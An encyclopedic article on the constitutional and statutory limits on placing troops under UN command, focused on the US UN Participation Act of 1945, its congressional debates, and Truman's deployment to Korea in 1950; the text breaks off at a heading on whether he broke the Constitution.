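# Domestic legal limits on placing national troops under United Nations command

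## Command, operational control and the ways troops reach the United Nations

Domestic legal limits on United Nations command are the constitutional provisions, statutes and executive policies that determine whether a state's soldiers may serve under a UN commander, and on what terms. The UN has no army of its own, so its military contingents are made up of troops from member states' armed forces, each serving with their state's consent. Some states ask their legislature first, some leave the decision to the government, and some allow only certain kinds of mission.

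These national rules matter so much because the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty of 1945, does not by itself oblige members to send troops to fight. Article 25 does require members to accept and carry out the decisions of the Security Council, the fifteen-state body with primary responsibility for international peace. Under Article 41, the Council can order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations. If it considers those measures inadequate, Article 42 lets it act with air, sea or land forces.

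Under Article 43 of the UN Charter, all members undertake to make armed forces, assistance and facilities available to the Security Council on its call, but only "in accordance with a special agreement or agreements". Each agreement is to fix the numbers and types of forces, their readiness and their general location, and the states that sign must ratify it "in accordance with their respective constitutional processes". The Charter therefore contains a general promise of troops but does not commit any particular forces. It calls for the agreements to be negotiated "as soon as possible", but sets no deadline, no minimum contribution and no penalty if a parliament rejects an agreement. It also leaves each state to determine which of its institutions must ratify. No state has ever concluded such an agreement.

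The Security Council can require a member to join a trade embargo but not to send troops, and in practice it has relied on willing states for troops. Read alone, Article 48 might let the Council name the states that have to fight, because it says that all members, or those the Council picks, are to take the action its decisions require. But that reading would make the ratification clause in Article 43 pointless.

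Article 47 of the UN Charter created a Military Staff Committee, made up of the chiefs of staff of the Security Council's five permanent members, and gave it the "strategic direction" of any forces at the Council's disposal. The article left the question of who would command those forces to be "worked out subsequently".

### What a state hands over and what it keeps

"Command" covers several different powers, and much of the political argument about UN command comes from treating them as one.

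Full command is the whole authority a state holds over its soldiers. According to *Peacekeeping*, a November 2001 report by the US Congressional Research Service, it covers operations, logistics, training, discipline, morale, welfare, pay, promotions, courts martial and long-term medical care. Operational control is much narrower. It is the authority to organise and direct units in their mission tasks for a set mission and time, without power over discipline or internal organisation. Tactical control is narrower still and covers the movements and manoeuvres needed for an assigned task. A state that lends troops transfers operational control, or only tactical control, and keeps the rest of its authority.

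The UN has changed its term for the authority it gives force commanders. *Authority, Command and Control in United Nations Peacekeeping Operations* (United Nations, 2008) called it "operational control", and the policy that replaced it under the same title (United Nations, 2019) calls it "operational command and control". The new term does not transfer more authority, though it sounds broader. It covers assigning tasks, designating objectives and giving direction, while the contributing state keeps control of salaries, benefits and discipline. The 2019 policy was due for review in October 2021, but *How Peacekeeping Operations Work* (United Nations, 2026), a training lesson, still treats it as the governing policy.

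American military doctrine makes the same distinction in more absolute terms. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Multinational Operations* (2019), the President "always retains and cannot relinquish" national command over US forces. President Clinton's 1994 peacekeeping directive took the same position. Any multinational force therefore has at least two chains of command, one to the multinational commander and one to the troops' own government.

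### A battalion in a UN mission

When a state sends an infantry battalion to a UN peacekeeping mission, its government and UN headquarters first negotiate when and where authority over the troops will pass to the UN. The transfer usually takes place when the troops arrive in the mission area, though under the United Nations policy of 2008 it can also take place at their home base or at a staging post on the way. The government then confirms the transfer in an official communication that notes the unit's composition and strength. Any consent that domestic law requires must be in place by the time authority passes, because a foreign officer can then give the battalion orders.

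The force commander, the general in charge of the mission's troops, may order the battalion to patrol a road, hold a bridge or guard a camp. The commander may also place it under a brigade commander of another nationality or move it elsewhere in the mission area. Under the United Nations policy of 2019, redeployments and major operations also need the agreement of the head of mission, who is often a civilian. All of this authority is limited by the Council's mandate, the period agreed with the contributing state, and the geographic area of the mission. An order to cross into a neighbouring country outside that area would be invalid.

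The force commander may not promote anyone in the battalion, set anyone's pay or convene a court martial. If a soldier commits an offence, the UN can make preliminary inquiries, open its own investigation if the contributing state fails to start one in time, and send the soldier home. Only the contributing state can try and punish the soldier.

It is less clear whether a force commander may split the battalion. According to the Congressional Research Service, a foreign commander cannot separate units, divide their supplies or change their internal organisation. UN policy is less restrictive. The 2008 version allowed a force commander to give separate tasks to parts of a contingent after consulting its national commander and with approval from headquarters, while the 2019 version provides only for consultation "as appropriate". The sensible reading is that the force commander can send one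 company to guard a town fifty miles from the rest of the battalion, but cannot dissolve the battalion and hand its platoons to other contingents. A legislature that wants its soldiers kept together would be wise to have that written into the agreement with the UN.

The force commander also cannot keep the battalion once its government wants it back. The 2008 policy let states withdraw troops by formal communication, and the 2019 policy requires "adequate prior notification" of an early withdrawal, but neither gives the UN a veto.

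Under the United Nations policy of 2019, soldiers serving under UN control must not act on national instructions and must report any they receive to their UN superiors. If the instructions contradict UN orders, headquarters takes the matter up with the contributing state. But every contingent also has a national commander on site, who looks after personnel and supply and can take a dispute over the use of the troops to the force commander, then to the head of mission, and finally to the government at home. The policy lists the unit's tasks, its location and conflicts over the rules for using force as likely subjects of dispute. If the dispute remains unresolved, the UN can use only diplomacy, while the government can withdraw its troops, so the UN has less operational control in practice than on paper.

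### Three routes

National troops can come to act on the Security Council's behalf in three ways, and each puts a different question to domestic law.

The Charter describes one kind of force, under Article 43. A state would ratify an agreement naming the forces it would provide, and the Security Council could then call on them. Article 44 partly offsets the loss of control by requiring the Council, before it calls on a state that has no Council seat, to invite that state to take part in decisions about how its contingent will be used. A legislature's important vote would come at ratification, possibly years before anyone knew where the troops would fight.

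The Charter has no article on peacekeeping. The Council sets a mandate, and authority then runs from the Secretary-General through the head of the peacekeeping department to the head of mission and the force commander, bypassing the Military Staff Committee. The United Nations bases this chain on the Charter's description of the Secretary-General as its chief administrative officer. A memorandum of understanding between the UN and the contributing state covers personnel, equipment, money and standards of conduct. Because this memorandum isn't an Article 43 agreement, the Charter's ratification clause doesn't apply to it, and national law alone determines whether a parliament votes before the troops leave.

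The remaining route is a coalition that the Council authorises but does not command, in which the participating states arrange command among themselves. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish an integrated structure with multinational staffs, as in NATO, from a lead-nation structure, in which one state controls all the forces, and from parallel commands, which have no single commander. They advise against parallel commands. The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 combined these structures. According to the Congressional Research Service, American, British and French forces served under the US regional commander, Arab forces served under a Saudi commander, and a coordination centre linked the two. Within that structure, a brigade of the US 82nd Airborne Division served under the operational control of a French division.

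A coalition can put soldiers under a foreign general, just as a UN mission can. A law that forbids only "UN command" would not cover that arrangement, but a law requiring the legislature's consent before troops go abroad would.

### Four questions for domestic law

National rules on the subject look very different from one another, but nearly all of them answer one or more of these questions.

1. Who must consent? The government may be able to act alone, or the legislature may have to vote. Prior parliamentary consent means that troops may not leave until it has done so. Standing authorisation means that it has agreed in advance to a class or number of deployments, so that no vote is needed each time. The US has both: a 1945 statute reserves to Congress the approval of any Article 43 agreement, and a 1949 amendment lets the President detail a limited number of personnel to the UN without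 asking again.

2. Who may command? A state may accept a foreign general from an allied army and refuse one whom the UN appoints, or insist that its own officers stay in the chain.

3. For what purposes? Many rules turn on whether the troops may fight. The American standing authorisation of 1949, for instance, covers up to 1,000 people and only in non-combatant roles.

4. With what money and legal protection? Someone has to pay the troops and someone has to be able to try them. Under the model memorandum that the United Nations (2026) uses with contributing states, members of a contingent fall under their own government's exclusive jurisdiction for any crimes or offences. That shields them from foreign courts. It also means that if the home state's criminal law does not reach conduct abroad, there may be nobody able to prosecute.

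A limit on spending can also limit who may command troops. A bill before Congress in 1996 would have barred defence spending on most US forces under UN control unless their senior commander was an American officer on active duty. The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the US Justice Department that states the executive branch's view of the law, treated this spending rule as a rule about who may command and advised that it was unconstitutional. *Placing of United States Armed Forces Under United Nations Operational or Tactical Control* (1996), the office's opinion, calls the use of the spending power "immaterial".

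### American troops under foreign commanders before 1990

The American practice of placing troops under foreign commanders is older than any of these rules. In the War of Independence, George Washington gave the Marquis de Lafayette, a French major general, command of 2,000 Continental soldiers. The Congressional Research Service counted "at least seventeen" such operations between 1900 and 2001, twelve of which began before 1990.

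| Began | Operation | US forces | Who commanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Relief force in China, Boxer Rebellion | 2,000 | A British, later a German general, loosely, through a council of generals |
| 1918 | Allied armies in France | About 2,000,000 | Marshal Foch of France, as overall coordinator |
| 1918 | Murmansk, northern Russia | Three battalions | A British general |
| 1942 | Second World War | Various units | British commanders in Italy, Normandy, Arnhem and the China-Burma-India theatre |
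| 1948 | UN truce observers, Palestine | 327 at an early peak | Officers of several nations in turn, including Americans |
| 1949 | UN observers, India and Pakistan | Up to 28 observers and an air crew | Generals from Belgium, Canada, Australia and Austria in turn |
| 1950 | United Nations Command, Korea | One division, as of 2001 | An American overall; a South Korean over the ground component from 1992 |
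| 1951 | NATO | Major formations in wartime | An American overall, with German and British commanders below |
| 1962 | UN force, West New Guinea | 115 men and 10 aircraft | A Pakistani general |
| 1965 | Inter-American force, Dominican Republic | 21,500, soon cut to 12,000 | A Brazilian general |
| 1982 | Multinational force, Beirut | About 1,200 | Nobody; a liaison committee coordinated |
| 1982 | Multinational observers, Sinai | A battalion and support troops, capped by Congress at 1,200 | A Canadian general, as of 2001 |

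The count of twelve is generous, since it includes the Beirut force, which had no central commander, and Korea, which qualifies through an arrangement that began in 1992. The UN itself ran only three of the twelve operations: Palestine, India and Pakistan, and West New Guinea. Each of those three involved at most a few hundred Americans, who served as observers, support staff and aircrew rather than infantry. The list provides strong precedent for American troops serving under allies, but almost none for putting American combat units under the UN.

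Executive-branch lawyers often cite the First World War. The Office of Legal Counsel pointed to President Wilson's agreement in 1918 to place US forces under Foch, and to General Pershing's offer to Foch: "infantry, artillery, aviation, all that we have are yours". But Pershing refused to let the French and British use newly arrived Americans as individual and small-unit replacements in their own ranks. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US tried to keep total command at the level of a whole army, though the needs of the front often put American divisions under the tactical command of French and British corps commanders.

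Congress had also declared war on Germany the year before, so the President's authority to send those two million men to fight was not in question. The Foch episode is decent evidence about who may command American troops once they are lawfully at war, but it provides no evidence about who must consent to sending them.

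## 1919–1945: Congress reserves the right to approve troop agreements

The American rule on lending troops to the United Nations began as an argument about its predecessor, the League of Nations. In 1919, President Woodrow Wilson came home from Paris with the Treaty of Versailles, which included the League's founding document, the Covenant. Under Article X, members guaranteed one another's territory, and the League's Council could advise them to use force against an aggressor. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, so senators wanted to know who would decide whether Americans would fight if the Council advised it.

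Wilson assured the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in August 1919 that Congress would decide. *From Versailles to San Francisco* (Golove 1999), a history of how the UN Charter changed American war powers, quotes this assurance. Wilson also accepted a reservation to the treaty from Gilbert Hitchcock, a Senate ally, which described the Council's recommendations on force as "merely advice" that only Congress could accept for the United States.

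Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican who chaired the committee, wanted something stricter. His reservation to Article X, reproduced by Austin Community College, refused any obligation to protect another country, or to use American forces under any article of the treaty, "unless in any particular case the Congress" provided for it by act or joint resolution. It also described Congress as having the sole power to declare war or authorise the use of the armed forces.

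Some senators feared that the President would take the decision to go to war away from Congress, while others feared that the treaty would oblige Congress to approve. According to Golove, Lodge cared mainly about the obligation, while the charge that the President was usurping power came from senators such as William Borah, who opposed the League on any terms and ignored Wilson's concessions. The Council on Foreign Relations gives more weight to the fear for Congress's war power, which it thinks helped to defeat the treaty. The text of the reservation fits Golove's account better, since it opens by refusing an obligation. But the two worries overlap, because an obligation to fight would also leave Congress with little to decide.

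Few people in 1919 thought Congress had to vote on every use of force. Senator Thomas Walsh of Montana accepted that presidents could act alone in a narrow range of cases, and cited the Boxer uprising of 1900. The usual examples of such cases were repelling an attack and protecting American lives and property abroad. It is unclear whether Lodge's reservation would have limited presidents even in these cases. The reservation never took effect, because the Senate never approved the treaty and the United States stayed out of the League.

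### Roosevelt asks for authority in advance

The share of American voters who told pollsters that the country should have joined the League of Nations rose from 33% in 1937 to 73% in 1942. Franklin Roosevelt's administration planned a new organisation with troops on call, which the League had lacked. Wilson's answer no longer worked for this plan, because the threat of a prompt response would deter very little if every aggressor knew that Congress would have to debate first.

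In 1943, Senator Claude Pepper, a Florida Democrat, argued that the President could send a limited contingent to suppress aggression without a vote of Congress. Pepper agreed that only Congress could declare war and that it could not delegate the power, but he defined war as committing the full strength of the nation. He considered a limited contingent a police force, and he thought such a force should have met Hitler's move into the Rhineland. If Congress disliked what the President was doing, it could refuse to pay for it.

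The question of congressional approval reached the public in the 1944 presidential campaign. Senator Joseph Ball, a Minnesota Republican, asked whether the American vote in the Security Council should commit an agreed quota of troops without further approval from Congress, and promised to support whichever candidate gave the better answer. Roosevelt replied on 21 October that a policeman who saw a felon break into a house would not be very effective if he had to go to the town hall and call a meeting before making an arrest. The American representative, he said, must therefore be "endowed in advance by the people themselves", through Congress, with authority to act.

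Roosevelt wanted Congress to consent once, before any crisis, and the 1945 law followed that design. Ball endorsed Roosevelt, and the Republican candidate, Thomas Dewey, later adopted Roosevelt's position on the troops.

### Treaty, joint resolution or executive agreement

Roosevelt gave members of Congress four of the eight seats on the American delegation to the San Francisco conference that negotiated the Charter. President Truman, who succeeded Roosevelt in April 1945, sent the Charter to the Senate in early July. The Senate approved it on 28 July by 89 votes to 2, and four absent senators recorded their support. In *Truman, Korea, and the Constitution* (1996), an article defending presidential power, Robert Turner writes that nobody ever seriously doubted the result.

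Senators argued much more about the Article 43 agreements that were supposed to follow. There were three options for how the United States would ratify them.

John Foster Dulles, who had taken part in the San Francisco negotiations, suggested making the troop agreements as treaties. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 33 of the 96 senators could block one, and the House of Representatives has no vote. This worried supporters of the Charter, who remembered the Senate's rejection of the League of Nations and expected isolationists to try to block a troop agreement too. The two-thirds rule was unpopular enough that the House had voted 288–88 to remove it from the Constitution.

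A joint resolution, by contrast, needs a simple majority in each house. The case for this route was constitutional as well as tactical. Senator Scott Lucas of Illinois pointed out that the Constitution gives both houses the power to raise armies and make rules for them. Tom Connally, who now chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, added that the forces would cost money and that the House always claimed a say in spending. Ball doubted that the Senate could override the House's share of these powers by consenting to a treaty.

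The remaining possibility was an executive agreement, which the President makes alone. Senator Robert Taft, an Ohio Republican, thought this might be lawful. He reasoned that if the President had authority to make such an agreement at all, he could make it without Congress. But most senators expected some kind of formal vote.

In a message from the Potsdam conference dated 27 July 1945, Truman told the Senate how his administration would seek approval of the troop agreements (Congressional Record, 1945). He noted that senators had discussed both a treaty and a majority vote of both houses, and that they wanted to know which to expect before they voted on the Charter. For the agreements, he chose the second method and promised "to ask the Congress by appropriate legislation to approve them". The Senate received the message on the day of its final vote on the Charter.

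The message was useful to anyone worried about an executive agreement, but it was a statement of intent that a later president could have ignored. It also covered only the approval of the agreements, and Truman did not promise to ask Congress again when the Security Council called for the troops.

### Section 6, clause by clause

Congress turned Truman's promise into law five months later in section 6 of the *United Nations Participation Act of 1945*.

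Section 6 of the United Nations Participation Act of 1945 authorises the President to negotiate one or more agreements with the Security Council. This leaves negotiation to the executive, and the President may choose not to begin it.

Any agreement is "subject to the approval of the Congress by appropriate Act or joint resolution". This ended the argument over procedure by requiring only a simple majority in each house, and it means the President cannot bring an agreement into force alone.

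The same sentence lists what the agreement must cover, almost word for word from Article 43: the numbers and types of forces, their degree of readiness, their general location, and any facilities or assistance, including rights of passage. The Senate committee described "general location" as the places where the forces would be stationed, so the term refers to where they wait. Congress would not be approving a particular enemy, theatre of war or time limit. The section also sets no maximum size, and Dulles told the committee that the American contingent might amount to half of the Air Force or half of the Navy.

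Section 6 also doesn't mention who would command the troops. Congress could have raised the subject when an agreement came before it, but the Act neither permits nor forbids a foreign commander.

Under the next sentence, the President "shall not be deemed to require the authorization of the Congress" to make the troops available when the Council calls for them to take action under Article 42, so long as the agreement covers them.

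Suppose Congress had approved an agreement for two divisions, and years later the Council wanted to defend a small state against its neighbour. Under section 3 of the Act, the American representative votes as the President instructs, so the President could order a yes vote and then send both divisions. Congress would receive a special report on the decision under section 4 but would not vote on it. If the Council asked for a third division, the President would need Congress to approve a wider agreement before relying on section 6 to send it.

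The last clause deals with that third division by stating that nothing in section 6 "shall be construed as an authorization" to provide forces beyond those in the agreement. This withholds permission for the deployment but does not expressly prohibit it. A president who believed the Constitution already allowed him to send more troops could argue that the clause left his power untouched. A critic could answer that Congress had set the procedure for supplying troops to the Council and that the President had to follow it. The Korean War brought this disagreement into the open in 1950.

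Section 6 therefore requires Congress to authorise each agreement separately. Once Congress has approved an agreement, the President has standing authority to place troops at the Council's disposal under its terms, without a vote on each mission.

The arrangement reduced Congress's control over the use of American troops more than it reduced the country's. As Golove points out, the United States could veto any Security Council decision to use its forces, so no foreign government could send Americans to war without US consent. But the President controlled both the veto and the troops. Senators disagreed about whether Congress could intervene later. Pepper thought it could do so through its power over money, while Lucas told Senator William Fulbright that he did not agree at all that Congress could tell the President not to use the forces. The Act has no procedure for recalling the forces.

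### Section 5: economic measures without another vote

Congress gave up more control over economic sanctions than over troops. Under Section 5, when the Security Council calls on the United States to carry out measures under Article 41, the President may regulate or prohibit economic relations with a foreign country, as well as transport, post, telegraph and radio links, "notwithstanding the provisions of any other law". In 1945, a person who wilfully broke such an order faced a fine of up to $10,000 and up to 10 years in prison. In the Act as amended to December 2022, the maximum penalties are $1 million and 20 years.

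Congress would see and approve a list of forces before troops were committed, but Section 5 of the UN Participation Act requires no such agreement for sanctions and does not list permitted targets. In 1945, Congress therefore consented to embargoes against countries not yet named. The Security Council must have decided on the measures, and the President may act only "to the extent necessary" to apply them. Section 5 covers only non-military measures, so the President cannot use it to send troops.

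The difference follows from the Charter, under which sanctions bind members without any special agreement, so the President needed a legal means of complying straight away. But Congress has the constitutional power to regulate foreign trade, just as it has the power to declare war, and Taft thought transferring the trade power went too far. He proposed that sanctions lapse after three months unless Congress authorised them. Senator Millard Tydings of Maryland asked what would happen if every other member did the same and 51 parliaments had to debate each measure. The Senate rejected Taft's amendment by voice vote.

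Leverett Saltonstall, a Massachusetts Republican, asked whether Congress could overrule the President on an embargo. Connally expected "a terrible row" and saw little recourse except defeating the President at the next election or repealing the Act.

### The Wheeler amendment

Burton Wheeler, a Montana Democrat and one of the Senate's remaining isolationists, tried to restore a vote on each use of force. His amendment of 4 December 1945 would have denied the President authority to provide forces for action under Article 42 unless Congress had approved "in the specific case". The amendment was close to Lodge's formula of 1919 and would have applied even to forces in an agreement that Congress had already approved.

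Wheeler argued that the Constitution gave Congress alone the power to declare war, and that neither a treaty nor a popular cause could change that. During the Charter debate Pepper had asked him whether he knew of any poll showing that Americans did not want an organisation with "teeth in it". Wheeler replied that he would uphold the Constitution even if the whole country wanted to violate it. He accepted that a country under attack could fight back at once, and that not every use of arms was a war.

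Fulbright, an Arkansas Democrat, attacked the practical value of the power that Wheeler was defending. He asked whether Congress had ever had much influence on whether the country went to war, and Wheeler conceded that it had not. The admission was awkward for the amendment's sponsor, but it doesn't answer the constitutional argument. If presidents had often left Congress no real choice, that could equally be a reason to make them seek its approval earlier.

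Wheeler's opponents relied heavily on the argument that waiting for Congress would take too long. Connally warned that an invasion would be over before Congress could act. Senator William Knowland of California noted that the Senate had been debating the Act for about five days, roughly the time Germany had needed to overrun the Netherlands. This is a good argument against waiting for a vote in an emergency, but it doesn't show that Congress should never vote. A more modest amendment could have let the President send troops first and required approval within a few weeks, much as Taft had proposed for sanctions.

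Opponents also argued that the Senate had already committed itself. James Tunnell of Delaware said that the Charter bound the country, and that seeking Congress's approval every time would destroy the organisation's usefulness. The Foreign Relations Committee had taken the same view of case-by-case approval in its report on the Charter.

The treaty argument was weaker than it sounded. Sol Bloom, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee and had been a delegate at San Francisco, told the House that the obligation to provide forces would not take effect until Congress had approved an agreement. If so, Congress was still free to bargain over the terms. The stronger objection was that Wheeler's position conflicted with the purpose of Article 43. Members were to provide forces on the Council's "call", but Congress could have refused to release them each time.

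Taft opposed both the amendment and the Act. He thought the decision that mattered was the American vote in the Security Council, because once the representative had voted for force, the United States was "morally and legally obligated" to supply it. A debate in Congress afterwards would, in his view, come too late. He objected that section 3 let the President control that vote with no rules to guide him, and called this "the greatest power over life and death that has ever been given".

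The amendment lost 9 to 65, with 22 senators not voting. Turner concludes from the margin that the Senate did not expect presidents to seek specific approval each time they used force to uphold the Charter. That is right for forces under an approved agreement but less certain for anything else. The bill already required Congress to approve the agreement, so a senator could have rejected Wheeler's second vote because he was relying on the first.

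### Was enforcement action war?

The committees had an answer to Wheeler's constitutional objection. In its July report on the Charter, the Senate committee wrote that enforcement action by Article 43 forces "would not be an act of war" but international action to preserve the peace. The House committee quoted the passage in its report on the Act. On this reasoning, the President could send troops at the Council's call without infringing Congress's exclusive power to declare war.

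Senator Arthur Vandenberg, the senior Republican on the Foreign Relations Committee, defended the claim by stressing that the force's purpose was to keep the peace. A group of lawyers that included Philip Jessup and Quincy Wright argued that force authorised by the organisation would not count as war under international law. Supporters also cited the many times presidents had used troops without asking Congress. Vandenberg counted 72 and Connally about 140.

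The argument from purpose failed under questioning in the House. John Robsion, a Kentucky Republican, asked whether there would be a war if the other side fought back. Pete Jarman of Alabama answered that if the fighting spread far enough it would be a war, but not an "aggressive war". That reply works only if the Constitution leaves defensive wars to the President. Turner believes it largely does, because the law of nations at the founding required a declaration only from a state starting an aggressive war. Louis Fisher, the scholar Turner was answering, held that the framers expected Congress to approve in advance any use of force against a foreign government. Even on Turner's view, defending a distant country at the Council's request is very different from repelling an attack on the United States.

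The lawyers' argument was sound as a matter of international law, but whether other countries regard a conflict as a war is a separate question from which branch of the American government may take the country into it.

The precedents were numerous but minor. A legal scholar of the time, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, described them as "fights with pirates", small naval landings, and pursuits of bandits or cattle rustlers across the Mexican border. Lucas, who supported the Charter, admitted to the Senate that "there are no precedents" for what it was discussing. He also told Fulbright that the Charter would give the President new power. Without the Charter, Lucas thought, the President could not send troops to stop a dispute between Bulgaria and Romania that involved no American interest. The committee's report had instead relied on powers that presidents already held.

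Pepper's argument from scale holds up best. He contrasted sending 100,000 troops as part of an international police force, at a cost of $1 billion, with sending 4 million troops to war, at a cost of $300 billion. It is reasonable to treat a small, short operation as something less than war. The veto offers some further support, because the Council could not order force against a permanent member that objected.

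But section 6 set no upper limit on the size of the force, and using half of the Air Force would go beyond police work. The President also could not control how hard the other side fought. In Pepper's own example, a force sent to remove German troops from the Rhineland might have succeeded without a battle, or it might have started a European war. Pepper's test would have classed the same order as police work in the first case and war in the second, and nobody could have known which it would be when the troops left.

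So the committees' claim was defensible for limited operations but wrong as a general rule. Their argument that Congress had to approve Article 43 agreements didn't depend on that claim. The Senate committee based the requirement on Congress's powers to raise armies, maintain a navy and make rules for both. This explains why section 6 has Congress approve the numbers and types of troops but not which country they will fight.

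Golove accepts that the Charter broke with earlier constitutional practice, but argues that overwhelming public support made the change legitimate. In his view, the President may use limited force under a Security Council resolution, but major wars still need Congress's approval, and Congress can forbid American participation. That is a sensible division of power, though the evidence that the public chose it is weak. In April 1945, 81% of Americans wanted to join a world organisation with police power, but that doesn't show they wanted to give up the vote in Congress. When a December 1944 poll asked who should decide on the use of force, people preferred Congress by two to one. Golove discounts that result because few people knew the details of the plan, but he found no later poll on the question.

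In 2024, the Congressional Research Service's *The Declare War Clause, Part 7* still described a debate over whether a Security Council resolution could take the place of a vote in Congress.

### The final votes

The Senate passed the Act by 65 votes to 7 on the day it rejected Wheeler's amendment, with Taft and Wheeler among the seven. *U.S. Part in United Nations* (1945), in New Zealand's Timaru Herald, reported the distinction senators had drawn, that the President would need approval for the numbers and types of forces, but not each time he supplied them to the Council.

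The House debated the bill for two hours and passed it by 344 votes to 15. It became law on 20 December 1945. Section 6 is still in force, and its final clause now makes an exception for section 7, the 1949 provision on non-combatant personnel.

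## 1946–1953: No agreement is signed and Truman fights in Korea without Congress

Congress never received an Article 43 agreement to approve under section 6 of the UN Participation Act. The talks on supplying forces to the Security Council failed as the Cold War set in, and Turner puts much of the blame on the Soviet Union, which had cast 41 vetoes in the Council by mid-October 1949. France had cast one, and the other permanent members none.

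The UN still needed small numbers of soldiers for work that nobody had planned for in 1945. It had peace commissions in the Balkans, Palestine, Kashmir, Indonesia and Korea, and the United States lent them military technicians to run transport and communications.

### Section 7: a small loan of non-combatants

Because no statute authorized these loans, the Americans on loan could not accept the daily allowances that the UN offered, and Washington was losing an estimated $200,000 to $300,000 in reimbursements. Congress dealt with this in October 1949 by adding section 7 to the Act.

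The text, reproduced in OpenJurist's *22 USC 287d1*, lets the President detail military personnel to the UN without a further vote if the UN asks for them and the President finds that agreeing is consistent with the national interest. They may serve only as observers or guards, or in another "non-combatant capacity", and no more than 1,000 may be on loan at once. The UN activity must be aimed at settling a dispute peacefully and must not involve the use of armed force under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on enforcement.

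The limits therefore apply to the mission as well as the job. A radio operator qualifies if he serves with a truce commission, but not if he is attached to a force that the Council has sent to drive back an invader, even if he never handles a weapon.

According to Turner, the number on loan had never passed 452, and Congress did not expect it to reach the limit of 1,000. Both houses passed the amendments by voice vote after very little discussion.

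At the hearings, Ernest Gross, an Assistant Secretary of State, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that under the Constitution American military personnel could not be made available to foreign powers or foreign organisations "except by authority of law". On that view, section 7 gave the President a permission he lacked, as well as fixing the allowances.

Turner, who takes the remark from the Congressional Record of 1951, finds its constitutional basis unclear. Gross may have had in mind Congress's power to make rules for the armed forces, which senators had relied on in 1945. He was only one official supporting a bill about technicians, and a congressman observed at the time that the President could already detail troops on his own authority to help Americans working with the commissions. Even so, the State Department's concession was notable, and it is in tension with the Office of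 Legal Counsel's 1996 claim that Congress could not stop a president from placing troops under UN command.

### The order of events in June 1950

North Korea invaded South Korea eight months after section 7 became law. The invasion began early in the morning on 25 June in Korea, which was the afternoon of 24 June in Washington. The table uses Washington dates.

| Date | Truman | Security Council |
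|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Sends arms and a survey group to Korea, and a fleet to Japan | Finds a breach of the peace, tells North Korea to withdraw, and asks members for "every assistance" in carrying out the resolution |
| 26 June | In the evening, orders air and naval forces to support the South Korean army below the 38th parallel | |
| 27 June | In the late morning, informs congressional leaders and then the public | Late in the evening, recommends that members help South Korea "repel the armed attack" |
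| 30 June | Announces ground troops, a naval blockade and air attacks on the North | |
| 7 July | | Asks contributing states to put their forces under a unified American command |

The Soviet Union was boycotting the Council because the UN had refused to recognise the People's Republic of China, so it cast no veto.

Truman ordered American forces into action about a day before the Council recommended military help. At the meeting on 27 June he assured congressional leaders that everything the United States was doing supported the Council's resolution, but the only resolution so far was that of 25 June. Mary Dudziak, a legal historian who worked through the administration's papers, argues in *The Gloss of War* (2023) that this resolution did not authorise force. She points out that the Council had toned down the American draft, replacing "act of aggression" with "breach of the peace", and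 that the British delegate had warned members not to go beyond the evidence. The resolution's phrase "every assistance" is loose enough to cover bombing, but nothing in her account of the Council meeting suggests that the delegates thought they were approving a war.

On 27 June 1950, India's delegate, who was presiding over the Security Council, received the American draft resolution half an hour before Truman's public announcement. The Council then suspended its meeting for five hours while India and Egypt tried to get instructions from home. The United States pressed for a vote without waiting for the instructions, and the resolution passed with seven in favour and Yugoslavia against.

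Turner answers "so what?" to the complaint that Truman moved too early. Article 51 of the Charter recognises a right of collective self-defence until the Council has acted, so the United States could have helped South Korea even if the Soviet Union had been present to veto. This is a good answer under international law, but it doesn't settle which branch of the American government had to decide. It also makes the Council less useful to Truman as a domestic justification, because the Council had not asked anyone to fight when he gave his order on 26 June.

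### American troops under American command

American troops in Korea served under an American general, as did the troops of the other contributing states. The resolution of 7 July let the United States name the commander of the unified force, and General Douglas MacArthur, who was already directing American operations, took the post. Dudziak says the resolution essentially legitimised a command structure already in place. Trygve Lie, the UN Secretary-General, deliberately acted as "no more than a post office" for offers of help. Truman lost patience with MacArthur in 1951 and replaced him.

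The force flew the UN flag, but its American members never left the President's chain of command. The Korean War is therefore almost no help in deciding whether a president may put American troops under a UN commander. It became important because nearly two million Americans served there over three years without Congress ever voting to authorise the war.

### Did Truman break the UN Participation Act?

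In his 1995 article *The Korean War*, Louis Fisher, then at the Congressional Research Service, accused Truman of breaking both the Act and the Constitution. Turner quotes the article at length.

Fisher argued that under section 6, the President could supply forces for UN military action only through an agreement that Congress had approved. Truman had no such agreement yet claimed to be acting for the UN, and Fisher thought this violated "the unambiguous statutory language" of the Act. He also read the 1949 amendments as confirming the restriction, since they let the President provide forces on his own initiative only for tasks outside Chapter VII. He concluded that the Act and its amendments left no room for unilateral military action by the President.

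Turner replies that section 6 governs forces that the United States promises in advance to hold ready for the Security Council, not forces that the President sends on his own authority. He considers section 7 even less relevant to Korea. Nobody suggested in the 1949 debates that it restricted combat deployments, or raised it against Truman in the debates after the invasion.

The wording favours Turner. Section 6 is about making forces available "to the Security Council on its call". In June 1950 the Council recommended that members help South Korea but made no such call, and Truman kept command of the troops he sent. The closing clause, which Fisher might have cited, withholds permission but doesn't prohibit anything. Section 7 likewise permits one kind of loan without forbidding anything else.

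So Fisher is right that the Act gave Truman no authority for the war, but wrong that Truman violated its terms. A better argument against Truman rests on the Act's design. Congress insisted on approving the size and type of any force before the Council could call on it. It would be strange if the same Congress had been content to let a president send a much larger force for the same purpose simply by keeping it under an American general.

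Turner can point to some evidence that senators had thought about this. In July 1945 James Tunnell asked Scott Lucas what would happen if no agreement of any type were ever made. Lucas answered that the country would still be "legally and morally bound to furnish forces of some kind". The next day Claude Pepper said that a president might choose to use American forces abroad alongside those of other nations, as in the Boxer Rebellion, but could not commit the country in advance without Congress.

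Pepper's remark is the clearest support for Turner's reading, but his example was the American force in China, which had been tiny. It is hard to believe that he and his colleagues had a war on the scale of Korea in mind.

The defeat of Wheeler's amendment did not authorize Truman to fight in Korea without Congress either. The senators who rejected a vote on each use of the troops still expected a vote on the agreement to provide them, and Congress held neither vote for Korea.

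### Did he break the Constitution?

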